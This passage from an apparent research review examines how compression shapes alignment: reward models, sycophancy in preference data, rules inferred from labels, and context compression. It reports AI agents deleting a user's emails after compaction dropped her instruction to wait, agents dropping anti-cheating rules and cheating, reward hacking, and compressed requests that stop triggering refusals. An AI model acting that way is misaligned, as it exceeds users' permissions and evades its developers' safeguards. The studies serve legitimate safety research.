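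A distinction between safe and harmful advice can thus come to depend on an angle of about one degree. Its reversal has little effect on ordinary accuracy scores: the models that now preferred harmful advice lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the angle must shrink for the preference to reverse. When they trained the underlying Llama language model directly on the same preferences, it also came to favour harmful advice, but the angle grew.

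### When a bias predicts the choice

Miao and colleagues define spurious features as ones that correlate with the labels but are irrelevant to human preferences. In their example, the detail in a long answer is relevant but its length is not. The objective doesn't include this distinction, because it measures relevance only by the labels. If annotators tend to pick the longer of two equally detailed answers, length carries information about the labels and is therefore relevant by definition. InfoRM did lead to much shorter responses than a standard reward model, which suggests that other features predicted these annotators' choices better than length did.

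Flattery is a more serious case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data, which Miao and colleagues also used. The researchers compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which one annotators chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

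*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the same data together with two other collections and found that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The data can still favor agreement on particular subjects or under particular instructions to annotators, and in those cases a bottleneck's objective does not encourage discarding that preference.

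A bias can share codewords, as danger did, so that a flattering answer gets the same codeword as a clear one. Suppose flattery settles the choice in 1 per cent of cases, all of which would otherwise be undecided. Including it in the three-codeword code supplies 0.01 bits about the verdict, ten times as much as danger, and adds only about 0.004 bits to the rate.

Nevertheless, InfoRM resists some biases. Li and colleagues planted one by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to one response in 80 per cent of their training pairs, usually the preferred one. They then added the same words to the worse response in each test pair. A standard reward model's accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points, and InfoRM's fell by 2.4. The planted phrase was a fairly weak clue, since it appeared in the preferred response only 70 per cent of the time, and a bottleneck discards weak clues first, whether they reflect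 biases or values.

Li and colleagues argue that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias that the objective doesn't mention. *IR³* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that methods like InfoRM act on everything without identifying which features cause the hacking. The alternative that Li and colleagues propose is to name the bias b and penalise only information about it:

maximise I(prediction; responses) − λ I(prediction; b)

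Here "prediction" is the reward model's guess about which response the annotator chose, and λ sets the penalty. With their method, the planted phrase reduced accuracy by only 1 point. The designer now has to specify what is irrelevant, as in Dubois and colleagues' method, so the method works only for biases somebody has thought of. A bias that is correlated with quality is also hard to remove. In the experiment on length, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

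Defenders of InfoRM can reply that these criticisms miss the method's purpose. Miao and colleagues say that their ultimate goal is to reduce reward hacking, and they judge InfoRM by the language models it produces. On this view, the annotators' choices are the target, and the bottleneck stops the reward model from learning chance patterns in its training sample. That aim is reasonable, and the experiments mostly support the claim that InfoRM achieves it. But the 2024 paper also makes a stronger claim, that the method retains only "key features reflecting human values", and this reply doesn't defend it, because nothing in the objective separates what annotators value from what merely influences their choices.

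Making a reward model more robust would not correct a bias that annotators share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised reward model with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit the annotators' preferences exactly. Such a model has no sampling errors for a bottleneck to remove. Training still moves the language model towards agreeing with users if annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake over answers that correct it. Annotators might do so because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception.

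## Compressing preference data into written principles

Researchers can't tell from a reward model's score why one response beat another, so they need further experiments to find a bias towards length or flattery. Two recent methods instead compress preference data into ordinary sentences, so anyone can read what information was kept. Both methods need a language model to turn the sentences back into choices, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the sentences and how much from the model.

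The older method reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgements and look for a constitution that would reproduce them. Let p_o be the annotators' original choices and p_M(c) the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the constitution c. The aim is to find the c that will

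maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The annotators' choices are therefore the relevance signal, an error is any pair on which M chooses differently, and every pair counts equally. The number of principles stands in for the rate, as the limit of three considerations did for the summary in the worked example.

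### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm builds a pool of candidates and then thins it out:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the annotator's choice, and proposes short rules that might explain it. One prompt asks specifically for rules that favour bad traits, in case the annotators rewarded those.
2. The algorithm groups similar rules by clustering their embeddings.
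3. It keeps one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair. The rule votes for one of the responses or counts as irrelevant.
5. The algorithm drops rules that don't help, along with rules that are relevant to less than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on 30 invented pairs that followed arbitrary tastes, such as preferring cats to dogs. They then used human choices from AlpacaEval, which has 648 pairs. They used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. They also reversed the human labels to see whether a constitution could make a model choose responses it would not normally choose.

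| Labels | Judging model | Agreement without a constitution | Agreement with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Human choices | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Human choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Human choices, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

The first row shows that a few sentences can convey preferences that a model would not have predicted. But on ordinary human choices, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the constitution than without it. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it relied on the short list instead of the more detailed understanding it already had.

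Readable principles can also show what annotators reward. In three of six runs on the human choices, the constitution included a rule favouring verbose or redundant answers. Annotators may not have chosen answers for that reason, and Findeis and colleagues claim only a correlation. The rule is still a useful warning, because a reward model trained on the same pairs could learn it without anyone noticing.

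### Principles that settle many pairs

Ranking rules by correct minus incorrect votes favours weak rules that apply to nearly every pair. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule for picking the "overly lengthy" response on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. It applied to 97.1 per cent of the pairs and was right on 57.1 per cent of those, a net gain of about 14 correct votes per 100 pairs. A rule that was always right but applied to only 5 per cent of the pairs would gain 5, and the 10 per cent cut-off would remove it anyway.

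Several of the more value-laden rules fall below that cut-off. A rule about divisive political statements was relevant to only 0.9 per cent of the AlpacaEval pairs and 1.8 per cent of the Chatbot Arena pairs. Even in PRISM, a dataset that concentrates on controversial topics and values, it was relevant to only 6.6 per cent. PRISM annotators still rejected the divisive response about 61 per cent of the time. In the worked example, the default cut-off would keep the rule about sourcing, which applies in exactly 10 per cent of cases, and remove the rule about danger, however high the stakes.

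The principles depend on the data. When Findeis and colleagues drew 100 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which consist of attempts to provoke harmful answers, every resulting constitution contained a principle against promoting illegal acts. The constitutions from the helpfulness data often dealt with tone and engagement instead.

There is a good statistical reason for the cut-off, though. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) revisited the method with newer models and a selection rule that had no such minimum. In one run on AlpacaEval, half of the 30 selected principles applied to no more than about 2 of the 520 training pairs. The median principle was right every time it applied in training, but median accuracy fell to 60 per cent on the test pairs. A principle that has been right twice may be important but rarely needed,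 or it may have matched the labels by chance, and we can't tell which from that agreement alone.

### One constitution, several decisions

A list of principles does not specify what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues therefore separate the model that proposes principles, the model that applies each one to a pair, and the "executor" that combines the votes into a decision. The executor can be a language model that reads the whole constitution, or a simple rule such as a majority vote.

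Across three datasets and six language models, a language model and a majority vote using the same principles reached the same decision only 73.4 per cent of the time. The language model matched the annotators on 64.5 per cent of test pairs, while the majority vote matched them on 60.7 per cent. The language model's lead doesn't necessarily mean that it followed the constitution better, because it could decide which principles mattered, interpret vague ones and add criteria of its own.

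The meaning of a principle also depends on which model applies it. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2 per cent of the time. When the same model repeated the task, its answers matched 80.5 per cent of the time. The models' own inconsistency can therefore account for most of the disagreement between them, but the remaining gap of about eight percentage points seems to reflect different readings of the same principle.

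Better principles reduced the dependence on the executor. Clifford and colleagues dropped weak candidates early and had a model rewrite borderline ones using examples where they had failed. The rewrites often added exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless the user asked for brevity. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4 per cent, and their accuracies almost converged, at 65.5 and 64.6 per cent. Different models still disagreed about what the principles meant nearly as often as before.

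### Auto-Rubric: finding a reason for each choice

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) uses a different objective to decide which sentences to keep. Its method, Auto-Rubric, processes preference data in batches of ten pairs, alternating between finding rubrics (criteria for judging a response) and compressing them.

For each pair of responses, a language model proposes rubrics that might explain the annotator's choice, then uses them to judge the pair. If it picks the wrong response, it receives feedback and revises the rubrics, for up to ten rounds. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the share of pairs that the rubrics explained rose from 86.1 to 95.8 per cent over these rounds.

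The check ensures that most rubrics can account for the choice that produced them, but a rubric that passes may be a rationalisation rather than the real reason for the choice. Human annotators make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a procedure that explains 96 per cent of their choices probably explains some of the mistakes too.

### Coding rate

The compression step turns each rubric into an embedding and looks for a set R that is as varied as possible. It measures variety by the coding rate:

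C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are the embeddings, so EᵀE is a table of how similar each rubric is to every other. I is the identity matrix, |R| is the number of rubrics, and ε is the error tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant, det, grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions.

Compression normally minimises rate, but Auto-Rubric maximises it because a set of rubrics that takes many bits to encode has little repetition. The algorithm starts with one rubric and repeatedly adds whichever raises the rate, C(R), the most. It stops when the gain stays below 0.002 for two batches in a row.

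Consider three rubrics:

- A: "Cites a source for each claim."
- B: "States where each claim comes from."
- C: "Warns about a dangerous drug dose."

Suppose that every embedding has length 1, that A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and that C is unrelated to both. With natural logarithms, the coding rates are:

| Set | Coding rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.805 | |
| A and B | 0.842 | +0.037 from adding B to A |
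| A and C | 1.099 | +0.294 from adding C to A |
| A, C and B | 1.096 | −0.002 from adding B to A and C |

The algorithm starts with A, adds C, and leaves out B. Adding B would produce a negative change because the formula divides by the number of rubrics, so a near-duplicate reduces the weight of the others without adding a new direction.

The results would be the same if C were "Uses British spelling" and its embedding were equally unrelated to A and B. The formula does not include labels, frequencies or stakes. If 40 pairs had produced a rubric about sources and one had produced the rubric about doses, the algorithm would still select one of each over two about sources.

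This is much better than ranking by votes at keeping rare principles, but only if a sampled pair involves them. Auto-Rubric stopped after 70 pairs. At the frequency in the worked example, probably none of those pairs would involve danger, in which case there would be no rubric about danger to select.

The last step can also lose a rare principle. A language model organises the roughly 60 selected rubrics into five broad dimensions, each with several specific checks. For HelpSteer3, the dimensions were factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, thorough coverage, and faithfulness to tone and context, and none was about safety. Neither the coding rate nor the annotators' labels influence this step.

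### When the coding rate levels off

Xie and colleagues argue that the process stops early because a small set of criteria governs human preferences. The gain in coding rate turned negative in the sixth batch, and they conclude that the remaining 98.5 per cent of the data essentially repeats the same principles.

However, part of this levelling-off is built into the formula. If the embeddings have length 1, the coding rate cannot exceed 1/(2ε²), which is 2 at ε = 0.5, no matter how many rubrics there are. At that ε, n completely unrelated rubrics have a coding rate of (n/2) ln(1 + 4/n), which is already 1.68 for ten rubrics and 1.94 for sixty. The gains would therefore shrink quickly even if people had an endless supply of independent criteria.

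Unrelated rubrics would never produce a negative gain, so the rubrics did become repetitive. But one language model wrote them all, and its habits of phrasing may explain some of the repetition. The data the algorithm did not examine could also contain rarer considerations.

Auto-Rubric's coding rate, C(R), is better understood as a score for variety than as a number of bits. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, the standard formula closely approximates the rate-distortion function of Gaussian data when the permitted error ε is small. The version in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) multiplies the similarity term by the number of dimensions d, which Auto-Rubric leaves out. This omission has the same effect as raising ε from 0.5 to 0.5√d. With more than four dimensions, the permitted error is then larger than the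 embeddings themselves.

Selecting rubrics by coding rate seems to help. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, rubrics selected this way scored 82.3 per cent on RewardBench2, compared with 79.1 per cent for randomly selected rubrics and 75.6 per cent for no rubrics. Random selection was enough to produce more than half of the improvement over using no rubrics.

### Seventy pairs against 26 million

Using rubrics from 70 preference pairs, a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 80.91 per cent on RewardBench2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20 per cent. Xie and colleagues conclude that "alignment signals are highly compressible".

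Other results in the same paper suggest a different explanation. Qwen3-8B already scored 74.37 per cent without rubrics, so the 70 pairs account for 6.5 points. A general judging prompt written by people raised the score to 78.93 per cent, which also beats the trained reward model, and used no preference pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI reached 79.73 per cent.

The same rubrics helped Llama-3.1-8B, another model of the same size, far less, raising its score only from 43.80 to 45.36 per cent. Yet a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.50 per cent, higher than Qwen3-8B with the rubrics. Llama could evidently represent the preferences, but the written rubrics did not convey them.

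How short a description can be depends on the decoder used to interpret it. The HelpSteer3 rubrics are about 3,500 characters, or 3.5 kilobytes, but the decoder, Qwen3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the decoder is counted, the rubric-guided judge is as large as the reward model it beat.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this dependence precise. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

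C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of the shortest one found gives an upper limit. For the language model Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to reach 72.2 per cent on a test of school mathematics. That is too little space to explain English and arithmetic, so the program must mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

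Later training further shortens the programs needed. After its initial training on text, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After the further training that turned it into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this further training included the training data for the mathematics test, which could explain part of the drop in program length.

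Their definition fits the rubric results well, although they did not test values. The judges had already been trained as assistants, which usually involves a lot of preference data. The rubrics probably indicate which of the distinctions the judges have already learned they should apply. None of the five dimensions in the HelpSteer3 rubrics concerns safety, yet with Qwen3-32B as judge, the rubrics raised the safety score on RewardBench2 from 77.1 to 87.5 per cent. The knowledge of what is harmful must have come from the judge.

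The reversed labels in Findeis and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case. GPT-4o matched 66.4 per cent of them with a constitution of five principles, while reversing its unaided choices would have matched 72.3 per cent. Relative to GPT-4o, the opposite of ordinary human preferences therefore takes one bit to describe. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's minus sign, and it shows that the length of a description reveals little about the values it describes.

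A short text can depend on its decoder's knowledge and still be useful if it improves the decoder's judgements. Laws and instructions also rely on what their readers know. This dependence becomes a problem when readers differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 67.5 to 76.8 per cent. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 rules. For two of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than 85 per cent of the scenarios. One of those two required a response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

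More detailed definitions don't always resolve disagreements. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined cases on which three recent frontier models still disagreed after reading long definitions. In most of the sampled cases, each model cited a different provision of the same document. A human could reach a verdict only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the document did not specify.

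### Different principles, equal fit

Even with a fixed reader, the data may support more than one set of principles. Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on PRISM with two different language models, and the two systems matched 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the test choices. One constitution emphasised understanding the user's concern and portraying a character faithfully, while the other favoured inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. Each model applied its own constitution, so part of the similar accuracy may come from preferences the two models already shared.

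Auto-Rubric gives a similar result. Xie and colleagues also derived rubrics from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. One of the five dimensions in the UltraFeedback rubrics was ethical responsibility, which has no counterpart in the HelpSteer3 rubrics. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the two sets averaged 84.42 and 84.60 per cent over four benchmarks. These scores don't show whether ethics belongs among the principles.

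Compression can identify preferences under stricter conditions. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares economic models of choice by description length, which combines how well a model fits the data with a penalty for how many other datasets it could have fitted. In simulations with two candidate models, one of which had generated the data, this method picked the true one 99 per cent of the time, while selecting by ordinary prediction error sometimes gave the wrong one. But the researchers had fixed the candidates in advance. With written principles, a language model proposes the candidates, which may not include the true one, and counting sentences doesn't penalise a vague principle that a judge can stretch to fit almost any choice.

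Two equally accurate constitutions can also disagree often. If each is wrong about 34 per cent of the time, they could make different choices on as many as 68 per cent of the pairs. Researchers can collect new labels on those pairs to compare the two constitutions, but no such test exists for the reversed values in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

Some rival rules and constitutions are harder to tell apart. Few pairs distinguish a rule favouring length from one favouring detail, and two constitutions that differ only in a rule about danger would seldom lead to different choices on ordinary test pairs. Researchers could find or write pairs that separate them, but they would first have to suspect that the rule was missing. If they did, they could also add it to the list, which is much easier than adding it to the weights of a reward model.

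## Compression that keeps meaning and weakens refusals

A written principle, like everything else in a model's context (the text it works from when it answers), has no effect unless the model acts on it. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, so developers compress them too. They usually judge a compressor by its semantic fidelity, or how well it preserves meaning. A separate standard is behavioural fidelity, or whether the model does the same thing with the compressed text as with the original. Recent experiments suggest that a compressor can preserve the meaning of a request and still change how the model responds to it.

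### Requests compressed into vectors

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested compressors that replace text with a shorter series of vectors. An encoder network produces the vectors, and a language model, the decoder, works from them instead of the words. Training rewards the encoder for vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct the text. It therefore penalizes failures to reproduce the wording, averaged over the training text, and nobody labels any part of the text as more important than the rest. They tested two designs, the In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE), which always produces the same number of vectors, and ARC-Encoder, which produces more for longer texts.

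Such compressors normally shorten documents and leave the user's request as plain text. Nguyen and Lin compressed the request too, so the decoder saw only the compressed version. They tested 156 harmful and 156 safe requests of their own, along with two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused before and after compression.

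| Model and compressor | Their own requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |

Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, though by very different amounts. The models refused almost no safe requests with or without compression. All four models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the table is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in current models.

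Nguyen and Lin say that compression preserved the meaning of these requests, but they don't report reconstruction scores for them or compare ordinary answers with and without compression. Some refusals may therefore have disappeared because compression changed the request, since an answer to the wrong question also counts as a non-refusal. This probably doesn't explain all of the missing refusals, because in the examples they print, the models' answers plainly address what the user wanted and comply with it.

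### Information that the model no longer acts on

To see what had changed inside the decoder, Nguyen and Lin trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict, from the activations for an uncompressed request, whether the model would refuse. The classifier's weights w define a "refusal direction", and the product w · h measures how far an activation h points along it. For harmful requests that the model refused, w · h was positive in every layer. After ICAE compression it became negative, and in most layers it was close to the values for requests the model doesn't refuse. This fits the change in behaviour, but it is a correlation, and they fitted the direction only to uncompressed inputs.

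Their proposed repair, Memory Steering, gives better evidence about what went wrong. They estimated how an explicit safety cue shifts the compressed vectors and added that shift to the vectors of new requests. A small classifier scaled the shift according to how likely each vector was to encode something harmful. At the strongest setting, Mistral's refusal rate on HarmBench returned to 57.5 per cent, the same as without compression, and on AdvBench it rose to 81.2 per cent, well above the rate without compression. With the classifier, the model still refused almost no safe requests. The method needs a fixed number of vectors, so it doesn't work with ARC-Encoder.

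The classifier's only input was the compressed vectors, and processing a code cannot add information about the original. The vectors must therefore still have contained a good deal of information about Y, whether the request was harmful or safe, so I(T;Y) was still substantial after compression. This information was apparently in a form that no longer triggered a refusal.

Measuring information in bits cannot detect this kind of failure, because mutual information doesn't depend on how a code represents what it contains. A similar failure occurred in the reward models in Puri and Prakash's experiments, where a distinction survived as a very small angle but stopped affecting the score as it should. If the reconstruction is good, the decoder could avoid the failure by writing out the request in words and then responding to those words, but this would give up most of the savings from compression.

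### Instructions lost in summaries

Compressors that produce ordinary text can lose the information altogether. AI agents that work for hours fill up their context, and the usual solution is "compaction", in which a model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her emails. Yue said compaction had "lost my original instruction", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, but she was not sure whether some leftover instruction to be proactive had also played a part.

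In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction to wait, and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

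Losing the instruction was most of the problem, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction. In one session reproduced in the paper, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating one sentence may not be enough to correct that description.

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. Heavier compression preserved fewer instructions. As the context grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the summaries stayed about the same length but kept fewer of the instructions. In one set of sessions, summaries of the shortest contexts kept about 90 per cent.

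Real sessions look better overall, with a revealing pattern in the losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 requirements that users had given to coding agents. The next summary dropped 19 per cent of them:

| Type of requirement | Dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

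In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Losses varied widely between models, with GPT-5.3-Codex losing 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 losing 0.51. Yet for the models with the longest contexts, compacting more often had no measurable effect on task scores. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what is needed to continue the task when they write a summary, and that prohibitions are left out because they are needed "only to continue correctly". They did not find that losing the rules caused cheating, which had begun before the first compaction.

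In information bottleneck terms, the relevance variable here is the next stage of the work. A summary that omits "don't touch the database" predicts most of that work as well as one that includes it.

### A code that was never asked to keep refusals

A defender of these compressors could say that an encoder with low average reconstruction error has met its objective, which never included keeping refusals. Nguyen and Lin largely agree, pointing out that the encoder's training included no safety data and no penalty for failing to trigger a refusal. They also used the compressors in a way their designers hadn't intended.

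The reply is right about the objective, but anyone who relies on the compressor still has the problem. People choose a compressor by its scores, and *CompAct-Bench* (2026) points out that older tests mostly measure how much of the original content survives, whereas an agent needs the information its future actions depend on. Average scores can also hide damage from other kinds of compression. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals when its working memory was stored at lower precision, while perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, rose by only 3 per cent.

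A designer could make the distortion measure depend on the model's behaviour. If the relevance variable Y is the response the model would give to the uncompressed request, turning a near-certain refusal into a near-certain answer becomes a large error. But the objective still averages distortion over all requests. If harmful requests make up 0.1 per cent of the total and each adds 10 bits of distortion, together they add 0.01 bits per request to the average. An encoder could reduce the average more by slightly improving its handling of the other requests, so the designer would still have to give harmful requests extra weight.

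This measure would also preserve the model's mistakes, such as refusing a harmless question about medication. Developers train refusals to reflect their judgement of what is harmful. Nguyen and Lin's results therefore concern whether that judgement still takes effect after compression, not whether it was correct.

Wang and colleagues used a more direct repair, in which a separate program extracts the user's standing instructions and appends them to the summary, so they don't compete with the task for space. Retention of the instructions rose above 90 per cent, and the agents complied 93 to 96 per cent of the time. This works because the researchers had decided in advance that such instructions matter. The program couldn't extract an expectation the user never stated, such as not emailing their employer.

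### Categories of ordinary things

The losses so far come from particular compressors. *From Tokens to Thoughts* asks whether language models in general trade meaning for compression differently from people. The human side of the comparison comes from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged which items belong to categories such as birds and how typical each one is. For the models, the researchers grouped the embeddings of the same words with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They scored each set of categories by

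L = I(X;C) + (1/|X|) Σ_c |c| σ_c²

where X is the item, C is its category, |c| is the number of items in category c, and σ_c² is their average squared distance from the category's centre. The first term is the rate. Sorting eight items into two equal categories costs one bit, and sorting them into four costs two. The rest of the formula is the distortion, and a lower L means a better trade-off.

Clusters from all 40-plus models scored better than the human categories. They also matched the human category boundaries fairly well, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But the models' embeddings poorly reflected typicality, such as people considering a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The correlation between human typicality ratings and each item's similarity to its category's name was 0.38 for BERT, an older model, and below 0.15 for most models that generate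 text. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at reflecting typicality.

The paper concludes that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" detail because it is useful. The typicality results are reasonable evidence that models lose fine distinctions, but the scores for L are harder to interpret. K-means minimises the squared distances that count as distortion in L, so the models' clusters had a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

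Other research finds that human systems of categories, including colour names, come near the best trade-off an information bottleneck allows. So whether people look efficient seems to depend on the distortion measure. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) starts from this evidence and finds that some of the leading models it tested settled on simpler systems. The benefits of efficiency are also disputed. *From Tokens to Thoughts* found no correlation between L and general ability, while Conklin and colleagues, using a different measure, found that models that compress more optimally do better on benchmarks.

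These experiments didn't involve values. They didn't test whether models also blur the difference between typical and unusual harms, such as a punch and a withheld diagnosis, though that is a natural guess. A code could also preserve how typical a harm is without preserving how much is at stake, or the reverse.

### Different kinds of good

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They started with 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication, to very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. Each sentence had four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mentioned a background object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, at different prices.

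People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two sets of ratings. Several models were much worse at separating them. Qwen 2.5 7B, rating grammar from −10 to 10, gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed the quality they were meant to measure, and how closely they followed human morality ratings.

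| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with morality | Economic ratings: with price | Economic ratings: with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Some of the closed models mixed up morality and price, though they did not confuse grammar with morality. One weakness of the economic results is that Cho and colleagues compared the models' ratings with retail prices rather than with people's ratings of economic value. The models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and a person given that instruction might reasonably think a donated kidney is worth more than the watch. The researchers report that their results held up when they changed the prompt, but comparing the models with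 human ratings would be a better test.

Moral content affected the models' other ratings, but grammar and price barely affected their moral ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher. Cho and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates good acts from bad ones. Removing each activation's component along this direction had not worked reliably, so they reversed it while the model was rating. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so moral content had evidently been interfering with the economic ratings.

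Cho and colleagues suspect that compression is partly responsible for models confusing different kinds of good. People call deeds, sentences and watches "good", and a network that saves space by merging things with similar uses might represent them together. Training on preferences might reinforce this, since a reward model can give the same score to answers that are good in different ways. But models without preference training already showed the confusion. The experiments also did not vary or measure compression. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with different penalties on rate and check whether the kinds of good merge as the penalty rises.

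## Sparse autoencoders as lossy codes for activations

A researcher checking whether a model has merged two kinds of good would probably use a sparse autoencoder to look for separate concepts in the model's activations. But a sparse autoencoder is itself a lossy code, so it can merge concepts that the model represents separately.

### Counting latents and squaring errors

In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the activation x at each token is a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list z, which gives the strength of every latent and consists almost entirely of zeros. From these strengths, the latents' directions d and a constant b, the decoder computes the reconstruction:

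x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to

minimise E[‖x − x̂‖²] + β E[number of active latents]

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Both terms are averaged over the training data, usually ordinary web text. The number of active latents is awkward to optimise, so ReLU designs penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead, while TopK designs have no penalty and keep only the K strongest latents.

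*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats this as a rate-distortion problem. A sender and a receiver share the dictionary in advance, and the sender transmits only the strengths. The rate is the average number of active latents, the distortion is the squared error, and β is the penalty per active latent instead of per bit. The count is a rough proxy for bits, since a latent that is always on adds one to the count even though the receiver could have predicted it would be on.

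A sparse autoencoder's objective has no relevance variable, so researchers hope that minimizing it will find the model's own concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction and adds the directions of the concepts that apply. If only a few apply at a time, a dictionary of the model's concepts gives a short and accurate description of any activation. A concept of honesty that the model uses should then appear as a latent, even though no one has defined honesty, and researchers could test whether it predicts people's preferences. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that sparse autoencoders recover the true concepts in some toy models.

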